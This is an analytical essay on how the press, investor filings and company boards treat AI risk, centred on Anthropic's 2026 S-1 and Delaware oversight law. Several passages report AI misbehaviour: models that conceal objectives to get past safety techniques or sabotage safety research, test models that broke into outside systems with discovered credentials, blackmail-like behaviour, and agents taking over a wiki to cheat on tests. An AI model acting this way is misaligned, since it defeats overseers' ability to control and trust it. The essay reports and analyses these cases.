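*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the largest count of articles mentioning catastrophic risk. The researchers gathered English-language articles on AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify and classify the harms in each. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 7.2% mentioned existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or loss of control over AI. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations in 32.9%. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles that the researchers could read, including those that reported no harm.

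These figures could be quite inaccurate. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 hand-classified harms, it put 14.6% of them in an irrelevant category, and errors that common can distort a category as small as this one. The categories also split up catastrophic risk, because instructions for building biological weapons count as "content safety", along with sexual deepfakes. Paywalls are a more serious problem for studying the business press. The researchers could obtain only 26% of the articles they wanted, partly because many required payment or sign-up, and financial newspapers rely heavily on subscriptions. The Danish researchers lost 14 articles from Økonomisk Ugebrev, a business weekly, for the same reason.

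Newer studies add little. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 articles from the Journal, the Times and the Post into eight frames and found that they expressed fears of existential risk, disinformation, lost jobs, bias and environmental harm. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the Times and the Journal wrote most often about societal and economic effects. In Sanchis's data, negative coverage rose from 13% of articles in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026. Loss of human oversight, the leading risk in 2025, fell behind cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the rise in negative coverage did not reflect greater worry about losing control of AI.

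### What would show neglect

No one appears to have published separate counts of how often business and general news outlets have covered catastrophic AI risk since ChatGPT's release. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed articles published since 2020, but researchers have mostly studied other questions.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) comes nearest to such a count. It lists the number of US articles reporting AI harms for each outlet. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business and Quartz together published 3,142 of the 7,983 articles, or 39%, which suggests that business outlets did not ignore the harms of AI altogether. But "harms" is a broad category that includes biased hiring tools, and these seven outlets publish an enormous amount. If they published, say, 60% of all US articles on AI, 39% of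 the articles on harms would be a low share.

A proper test needs a standard of comparison, which could be the general press's coverage over the same months or a paper's own coverage of pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers named alongside AI in the 2023 extinction statement. The actual size of the risk would be the best standard, but experts disagree about it too much for anyone to use it.

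The test also needs a large sample. Suppose 3% of a business paper's AI articles concern catastrophic risk, compared with 6% of a general paper's. A researcher who reads 100 articles from the business paper will find about three, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 9%, which includes the general paper's figure. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.03², or 745, articles from each paper. The Virginia Tech thesis used 100 per paper, which is far too few to detect a difference of this size, though plenty for describing frames.

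A study based on specific events would take less work. A researcher could list the events in advance, including the extinction statement of May 2023 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and then check whether each outlet reported each one within a week, where it placed the story and whom it quoted. An outlet that missed most of the events while its general-interest rivals covered them would have neglected the subject by any reasonable definition.

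Before ChatGPT's release, one business newspaper was more favourable to AI than general newspapers were, and so were Danish trade journals in 2025. Catastrophic risk took up a small part of AI coverage across the press, but it is not known whether its share was even smaller in the business press. The evidence therefore does not yet show that the business press neglects AI risk.

### One resignation, several stories

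In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Journalists working from the same posts wrote quite different articles.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) and *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), from the British broadcaster LBC, both treated the event as a safety warning. The first headline uses the plural "insiders" largely because of Hubinger, a senior employee who is staying and whose warning is therefore harder to dismiss than one from somebody who is leaving. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the public's reaction. It described an online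 panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction, and reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views.

Fortune, a business magazine, ran at least two articles on 10 September about an AI warning that had spread widely. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, which the magazine filed under psychology, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. In the other article, Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream and asked what anyone should do about it.

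The technology site The Next Web covered the warning as a dispute. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted researchers who backed the warning with the Pentagon, which rejected it. A day later, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) treated it as a story about politicians. Disputes are easy to follow, and reporters can quote both sides without deciding who is right. They also encourage readers to pick a side based on what they already think of the Pentagon or Anthropic, which has no bearing on whether 10% is a sensible estimate.

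Coxon told the BBC's Sunday programme with Laura Kuenssberg that people still working at the AI labs were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). The BBC also reported that some lab staff had laughed at the extinction warnings. Both reports can be true, because the labs employ thousands of people and a reporter could find a few with almost any attitude. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If he is right, a reporter's impression of a lab would depend on which employees they knew. Only a staff survey could show how common either attitude is.

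None of these headlines was about money. The press began to frame its coverage around the market in November, when Anthropic listed its shares. The Korea Times led with the record valuation, while the Hindustan Times led with Amodei's vow not to compromise on safety. The two articles differ much more in emphasis and framing than in facts, since the valuation and the promise came on the same day and could easily appear in one article in either order.

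### Opinion pages and the case for scepticism

An editorial gives a newspaper's own position, while a column or guest article gives only its author's. The difference matters because papers often print both sides of a debate. On 4 June 2026 the Financial Times published an article by Javier Milei, Argentina's president, who wanted light regulation and legal status for companies run by AI agents. Four days later it published a reply from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned, in Sanchis's summary, that such companies could exploit legal and political systems without fearing the usual penalties. The exchange shows that the paper's editors thought the question worth the space, but not which answer they prefer.

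Columnists in the specialist press criticised AI developers that autumn. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* pointed out that companies asking governments to take more responsibility for AI were often also pressing for a huge expansion of data centres. It noted that only weeks earlier, Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had joined a gathering in North Carolina where the US government urged other countries not to interfere with AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* mocked founders who tell people that a product may replace them, or worse, and then seem baffled when people believe it. Both pieces address the warnings but aim their criticism at the people who issue them. Some critics go further and call the warnings a form of marketing.

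It is reasonable to argue that editors who treated extinction warnings coolly were doing their job. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* classifies claims about future progress without evidence as speculation, and a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is a claim about future progress. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 papers, also gives editors some support, concluding that the idea of humans losing control of AI remains highly contested. And a finance director reading the coverage can act immediately on a supplier that leaks data, but can do very little about superintelligence.

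That case justifies an article that reports a warning, explains the reasoning behind it and gives the grounds for doubt, but it doesn't justify leaving the warning out. A disagreement among experts about whether a technology could kill everyone is news, and investors in that technology have more reason than most to hear about it. Counting a newspaper's articles on the subject could show whether it is sceptical or neglectful, since a sceptical newspaper would have run many doubtful articles and a neglectful one hardly any articles at all.

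To be sceptical, editors would also have to apply the rule against speculation to good news, rejecting vendors' forecasts of abundance as well as forecasts of catastrophe. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that quoted only people without one.

Reporters can avoid forecasts by investigating what AI systems have already done, and readers don't need a view on extinction to see why such stories matter. In early September 2026 Reuters, which supplies news to banks and trading floors as well as newspapers, revealed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German website and used it to cheat on tests, according to LBC.

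## What companies tell investors about AI risk

Companies choose their own words in their reports to investors, who can sue if those words mislead them. Every US public company files an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a company going public files an S-1. Both documents have a Risk Factors section, which describes what could cost shareholders money, such as the loss of a big customer, a patent lawsuit or a cyberattack. Many companies have added AI to this section since 2023.

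### Why companies write risk factors

Companies write risk factors partly because the law requires it. They must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. For an event that may never happen, the US Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988), importance depends on how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. A manufacturer with a single factory would have to disclose a modest chance of losing it, but not a high chance of losing a delivery van. A company that leaves out a material risk may face action by the SEC, lawsuits from shareholders or even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

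Risk factors also protect the company. Shareholders who lose money have a weak case against a company that warned about exactly what went wrong, so its lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of. A 1995 US law gives companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. A company preparing an IPO therefore has even more reason to be thorough. But misleading warnings can get a company sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a shareholder suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because Alphabet had allegedly kept warning that security failures might happen when it had already found one.

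Disclosure law focuses on harm to the company because disclosure is meant to help investors decide whether to buy, hold or sell its shares. Harm to other people matters only to the extent that it hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. If a criminal used a model to build a weapon and the developer expected to pay $1 billion in damages, the material fact for investors would be the $1 billion. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies may therefore not discuss wider harms.

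Human extinction fits the test badly. It would wipe out every investment, so a warning about it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Mowshowitz observed that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. SEC rules also discourage companies from listing risks that could apply to any business. Extinction is that kind of risk for a supermarket chain, but an AI developer is in a different position because its own product might be the cause.

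### Three counts of companies that mention AI risk

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 10-K filings covering 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and noted which section each term appeared in. The share of companies with at least one such term under Risk Factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The researchers checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

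The Conference Board counted only companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom.

| Study | Companies covered | Earliest share disclosing an AI risk | Latest full-year or year-end share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | More than 7,000 US public companies | 4% (2020) | 43% (2024) |
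| The Conference Board | The S&P 500 | 12% (2023) | 83% (end of 2025) |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 1,362 UK listed companies | 2.8% of reports (2020) | 41.2% of reports (2025) |

These figures disagree less than they seem to, because the 43% and the 41.2% refer to roughly the same round of reporting. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues label a filing by the year it covers, and they downloaded the filings for their 2024 figure on 1 April 2025. Jaworski and Sutton label a report by the year it was published, so many of their 2025 reports also describe 2024. The two teams used different methods in different countries and got nearly the same result.

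The Conference Board's 83% is probably higher mainly because large companies disclose more. Among the British reports published in 2025, 68.6% of those from the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London market, mentioned an AI risk. On AIM, the London market for smaller companies, the figure was 6.4%. Jaworski and Sutton attribute the gap to AIM's lighter governance rules and to differences in company size and resources. The Conference Board's count also runs later, and disclosure was still rising quickly. Of the 339 British reports from 2026 that Jaworski and Sutton had collected by April, 66.4% mentioned an AI risk, although the full-year figure may differ.

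A single sentence about AI risk is enough to include a company in the American count. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that hackers were using increasingly sophisticated tools, including AI. In 2024 companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences about AI risk, and 26% of them mentioned AI under Risk Factors but not in the description of their own business. Some of these companies may be worried about what criminals or competitors will do with AI, and others may simply have adopted a paragraph that other companies were using.

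### Stock wording and substance

Jaworski and Sutton also tried to measure whether each passage contains useful information for investors, which a keyword count can't show. Their software pulled out every passage that contained an AI term or the name of an AI product or supplier, together with two paragraphs on either side. This produced 24,189 passages, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then sorted in two stages.

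In the first stage, the model labelled each passage with one or more subjects: the company's own use of AI, a risk, an outside supplier, a harm that had already happened, or AI in general. A passage counted as a risk only if the company attributed the possible loss to AI, so a paragraph that mentioned AI near a falling share price would not qualify. In the second stage, the model assigned each risk passage to one or more of ten categories, such as cybersecurity or regulation. It also rated how clearly the company attributed the risk to AI, and scored the passage's substance from 1 to 3.

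Grade 1 is stock wording that could appear unchanged in almost any report, for instance that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business. A grade 2 passage names an area of risk, such as compliance with AI regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing to prevent it. A grade 3 passage must give a specific mechanism and something concrete, such as a named system or a measurable target. Jaworski and Sutton give the example of a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by the third quarter of 2025. Investors can check whether the company met that deadline, so its lawyers may prefer the less specific wording of grade 2.

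In 2025, only 67 of the 1,561 British company reports (4.3%) earned a substantive rating for AI risk. Of the 643 reports that mentioned an AI risk, about 11% used only stock wording (grade 1), and 78.5% named an area of risk without giving details (grade 2).

The 4.3% covers only reports whose overall grade was 3. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common grade among its risk passages, choosing the higher grade in a tie. A report with three vague passages (grade 2) and two excellent ones (grade 3) would therefore count as grade 2. The share of reports with at least one grade 3 passage is no lower than 4.3% and may be much higher.

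Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's sorting against human labels on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages that belonged under risk, but 18% of the passages it labelled as risk did not belong there. A single person wrote the human labels, and the team then reviewed every disagreement with the model's answers in view, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The model's sorting into the ten risk categories is much less reliable. Agreement with the human labels averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as the number of labels both chose divided by the number of different labels chosen by either. If a person chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "operations", the score would be one third. Jaworski and Sutton say many of the model's extra labels were reasonable, so mistakes don't fully explain the low score.

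Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the vagueness. Annual reports may encourage hedged language, and boards may lack the expertise or internal data to write anything better. Companies may also want to show regulators that they are aware of the subject, or fear that specific statements will expose them to lawsuits and frighten investors. The format may not be the whole explanation, because 33.8% of the reports that described the company's own use of AI did so substantively, compared with 10.4% for risk. This suggests that companies can be specific about AI when they are proud of what they are describing. However, it is easier to be specific about software already in use than about a loss that may never occur.

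### Which risks companies name

In the United Kingdom, 27.4% of all reports in 2025 mentioned a strategic or competitive risk from AI, 25.7% a cybersecurity risk, 24.2% an operational or technical risk and 20.5% a regulatory risk. Effects on the workforce appeared in 8.5% and national security in 2.7%. Because the model has trouble with categories, the true order of the first three could easily be different.

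Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read a sample of sentences from 50 American companies' filings for 2024 to see what worried the companies about AI. They chose the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. On average a filing contained 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks, five on risks to society and two on reputation. The risks to society were mostly cyberattacks, fraud, breaches of privacy and unreliable systems. About 30% of companies in both the random and technology groups mentioned discrimination or toxic content.

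Large technology companies tended to blame AI risks on third parties who might misuse their models or supply faulty data, and seldom wrote about their own part in building the systems. Meta told investors that it might have no insight into, or control over, what other people did with its AI.

Loss of control hardly appears in either study, though neither team designed its work to look for it. The Maastricht researchers, whose sample included Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, the risks of several AI agents interacting, jobs lost to AI or AI's environmental harm. Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories don't include loss of control, so their model would have had to put such a warning in another category, perhaps operational risk. To check for missing categories, they had a model label 100 risk passages freely. It classified 96 of them, and they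 found no theme outside the ten. But if 1% of risk passages concerned loss of control, a random sample of 96 would still have a 38% chance (0.99⁹⁶) of containing none.

The silence is unsurprising for most companies that deploy AI, given what the law requires them to disclose. A bank has a risk to disclose if its customer-service chatbot could go wrong, but its investors would gain nothing from its views on superintelligence. Developers' silence about dangerous capabilities is harder to excuse, because those capabilities could expose them to lawsuits, new laws and public anger.

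Annual reports mention past harms almost as rarely. Jaworski and Sutton read every passage that the model had flagged as a past harm and found that only four of the 9,821 reports described an incident AI had actually caused. They think companies report incidents elsewhere, so the low count does not show that incidents are rare.

### Anthropic's S-1

In September 2026, while lawyers were still working on Anthropic's S-1, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) expressed keen interest in how they would turn the possible end of civilisation into a risk factor. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with great autonomy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern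 history to go to such extremes.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, a rival AI developer that went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Reuters' earlier page counts for Anthropic came from a draft. Anthropic (2026) submitted its first draft to the SEC confidentially on 1 June and amended it confidentially five times before filing publicly, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

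The length of Anthropic's risk section is weaker evidence of concern about AI than it seems. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, said that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. By Mills's figures, Anthropic wrote 69,800 words of risk factors, while Meta wrote 15,600 in its own IPO filing. But Quantinuum wrote 50,400, although it builds quantum computers, which don't raise the same fear of escaping human control. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business matters, such as computing contracts and its dispute with the Pentagon.

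Anthropic states on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But several of the warnings that reporters quoted follow the usual legal form and end with the company's own losses. Anthropic wrote that if models improve faster than it can make them safe, the result could be safety incidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that an accident involving a competitor's model could hurt Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and sweeping new rules.

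In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to the rest of the world, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. His objection applies at least as much to disclosure law as to Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to inform the people buying the shares. Still, people other than investors can learn from these disclosures. Anthropic disclosed that a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. This matters to investors because the company could have to bear the loss itself, but it also means that the victims could not count on compensation.

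### Candour or legal protection?

Mills describes the S-1 as "unusually candid", and parts of it do go well beyond stock wording. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could sabotage the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether models behave as intended might decline as a result.

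The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. These passages are far from stock wording by Jaworski and Sutton's standard, because no other company could copy them into its own report, whereas any rival developer could use the sentence about existential risk unchanged.

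Mowshowitz was less flattering in a close reading he published two days after the filing. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats making AI do what people intend as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as it can, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

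The quotation in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* supports the complaint about the passive voice. Anthropic attributes the concerns about catastrophe to people "within our organization" and to other researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants. An investor learns that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not whether the company agrees with them. The passages that reporters quoted from the S-1 contain no probabilities, but Amodei has been much blunter in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes.

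The two readings differ partly because they compare Anthropic's prospectus with different things. It is startling next to almost any other company's prospectus, but mild next to what Amodei and Hubinger have said elsewhere. Legal caution could explain both, since a lawyer protecting the company will include every danger but avoid any number the company might have to defend in court. The duty to disclose doesn't explain everything, however, because SpaceX faced the same rules and wrote far less.

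Outsiders also can't assume that Anthropic volunteered every warning, because SEC staff review drafts and may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after a review ends, and the letters may show which passages its staff requested. The SEC does not vouch for the final filing, as the S-1's cover states.

Press accounts of one passage differ on whether the behaviour it warns about has already occurred. According to Mills, Anthropic warned that AI models generally, including its own, had already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK reports that the concern is about advanced future systems and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude currently behaves this way. Both could be right if Mills is describing tests and IBTimes UK is describing ordinary use. The difference matters to investors because, as the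 Alphabet case showed, a company can get into trouble for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

Anthropic's S-1 also warns investors about recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors. The models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and the process could move too fast for the company to evaluate new models properly. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The filing therefore oddly presents both success and failure at the same project as risks to shareholders, although the two are very different for the public, since a company that fails to automate AI research first has harmed mainly its own investors.

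Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong despite these warnings. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. This was above its target range of $70 to $78, and investors had asked for several times the number of shares on offer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Investors may have ignored the warnings, or taken them seriously and still expected to make money. The S-1 also added little to what Amodei had already said publicly about his fears, so investors may already have factored the warnings into their valuation of the company. The wording of a prospectus can't show whether Anthropic acts as though it believes the warnings.

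### Earnings calls

Public companies also speak to investors on earnings calls, usually held every quarter, where executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Calls could be more revealing than filings because lawyers can't draft every answer in advance. But there is little evidence about how often AI safety comes up. None of the three disclosure studies covers earnings calls, and a simple word count would not measure this. Many mentions of "AI" are about products and spending, and a search for "safety" would also find drug trials, factory accidents and car recalls.

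A useful study would sort passages from the transcripts much as Jaworski and Sutton sorted annual reports, but with loss of control as a separate category. It would also record whether an executive or an analyst raised the subject. Analysts forecasting the next few quarters' profits have little reason to ask about a catastrophe that might come in ten years. Anthropic must now report its results every quarter, and its calls should show whether anyone asks about a danger it described in its prospectus.

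## How boards oversee AI

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of dangers that its managers have to control. At any company, the directors are responsible for checking on the managers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which a board chooses and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them, and companies often pay directors in shares so that they gain when shareholders do.

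Suppose a hospital group buys an AI model that summarises patients' records. Managers choose the supplier, test the product and decide which wards get it. The directors' job is to make sure someone counts the errors and tells the board if there are too many. The law requires a board to decide only the largest matters itself, such as mergers and the chief executive's appointment and pay. A developer's board could reasonably choose to decide on the release of a new frontier model too, but it doesn't have to.

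### The duty of oversight

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, so its courts largely determine what directors must do. Directors must set up and monitor a system that reports serious risks to the board. This duty of oversight is usually called the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to stop the payments to doctors.

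Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure that an adequate reporting system exists. He rejected a reading of an older Delaware case under which directors need not look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. But he thought directors who hadn't known about wrongdoing should be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, partly because a stricter rule would discourage capable people from joining boards. He called the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted mainly of new procedures.

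The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006 and classed the duty as one of loyalty rather than care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this matters because many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can protect them from claims of disloyalty. However, shareholders must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving negligence.

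The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case in which shareholders got past that obstacle. Three people died in 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated ice cream made by the Texas company Blue Bell. Managers had received ten positive listeria tests during 2014. Yet the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Sanitation appears once in the board's minutes for that year, when a manager told the directors that an outside audit had gone well.

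Blue Bell's directors replied that the company followed federal food rules and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court considered this insufficient because the board itself had to try to set up a system to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to a company selling almost nothing but ice cream. The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but didn't find the directors liable. The judges stressed that the question was whether the board had tried to create a system, not whether the system worked well.

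A board that has set up a system can still breach the duty by ignoring clear warnings, often called red flags. A case about Boeing shows how hard this is to prove. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Five years earlier, two crashes of another 737 MAX model had killed hundreds of people. Shareholders said the board had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing. The court dismissed the suit in August 2026, as Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Two Boeing committees oversaw safety, and the directors discussed it at every meeting. The judge reasoned that regular reports of problems might simply mean that the reporting system was working, and wrote, "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Skadden's *Delaware Court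 of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) likewise concludes that bad faith remains hard to prove, even after a widely reported event.

Shareholders did better in a 2025 case against Regions Bank. According to Yim and colleagues, the court inferred that the bank's directors had delayed ending an illegal practice for a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the revenue. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. It may have been the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

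As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Judging by earlier cases, a supermarket chain with a customer-service chatbot probably faces little legal risk, because the chatbot isn't central to its business. A developer whose directors received no reports on the safety of its models would closely resemble Blue Bell, but it could fix that with a committee and a quarterly report. If the report then showed that a new model sometimes broke out of its test environment, the directors might still vote to release it. As long as the release broke no law, a court might well treat the vote as a business decision and leave it alone, even if it later looked reckless.

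Because AI law is unsettled, directors are also unsure how much oversight is enough. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts AI with financial reporting, where detailed rules on audit committees give directors a baseline. The law firm argues that scattered checks by operating staff won't satisfy directors' duty of oversight, and that boards need a company-wide view of AI risk.

### Harm to people outside the company

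The Blue Bell opinion acknowledges the three deaths, but the lawsuit was about shareholders' financial losses. The shutdown left the company so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders' stakes. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, though people injured by a company may be able to sue it under other laws.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to extend directors' duties in a lawsuit, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He argued that most of Meta's public investors own shares in many companies, so they lose when Meta makes money in ways that damage the rest of the economy. One of his complaints was that Meta managed risks to community safety and human rights only when they threatened Meta itself. In 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that a company's directors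 owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company.

McRitchie's argument looks stronger when applied to catastrophic risk from AI than it did in his own case. Suppose releasing a model would add $50 billion to a developer's value but carry a 1% chance of destroying $10 trillion at other companies. The expected loss to those companies is $100 billion, twice the developer's gain, so an investor who owned shares in every company would want the release stopped. Under Laster's ruling, the developer's directors have no duty to consider that loss.

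Under the ruling, directors still may not knowingly break the law, even when the profit would exceed the fine. If a statute required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, directors who deliberately skipped the tests would be disloyal to their company. Laster thought such laws were the right way to protect outsiders, because a company that disliked strict duties in Delaware could move to another state.

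Directors may also choose to protect outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that boards have wide discretion to avoid harming others as long as shareholders tolerate it, and objects that parts of Laster's opinion obscure this discretion. A company can go further by writing a wider duty into its charter or, like Anthropic, by becoming a public benefit corporation.

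### Committees, expertise and the pressure to go faster

The full board can discuss AI, assign it to the audit committee, or set up a separate committee, as Alphabet recently did for risk. The audit committee already deals with controls and cybersecurity, so it suits most companies that deploy AI, but it may have little time for more work. A separate committee can spend more time on AI, although the other directors may stop paying attention to it.

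Few boards claim to have an AI expert. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% and technology expertise from 20% to 51%. Meanwhile, most S&P 500 companies had begun to disclose AI as a risk.

The release is unclear about what the 2.7% counts. It refers to directors in one place, but elsewhere compares the figure with the share of companies that disclose technology skills on their boards. If it counts companies, 13 or 14 of the 500 had an AI expert on the board. If it counts directors, and boards average 11 members, there were about 150 AI experts, possibly spread across more than 100 companies. Either way, companies decide which skills to list, and some may have listed a director with deep knowledge of AI under "technology".

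The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives, mostly from US public companies. 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent and 25% said it had low or no fluency. 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. The AI-related risks they said mattered most to their company were mostly enterprise risks, with 58% naming cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy and 27% legal liability.

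Directors may know about AI without using their influence to make managers more careful. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* describes a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of 351 chief executives and 274 directors at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of the chief executives, 61% said their boards were pushing AI transformation too fast. According to BCG, nearly 40% said boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing their growth strategy, and a third said boards overestimated how much human work AI could replace.

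Chief executives have an interest in saying that their boards have unrealistic expectations of AI, because it gives them an excuse for disappointing results. Still, a survey by the software firm Dataiku is consistent with the claim. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* reports that about 60% of the chief executives surveyed felt their boards were nudging them to do something with AI, and 80% felt their jobs depended on delivering clear AI successes that year.

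The directors in BCG's survey were more confident, with 75% rating their knowledge of AI as level with or ahead of their peers'. A director can keep up with peers who know very little, so this is not the same as rating their knowledge adequate, which is how The Next Web describes it. BCG also found that directors who were less confident about AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly, and suggests that their uncertainty was making them feel more urgency. Slow adoption could also explain the lack of confidence, since directors of companies that have barely adopted AI would have had few chances to learn about it, and they might be right that their company is slow.

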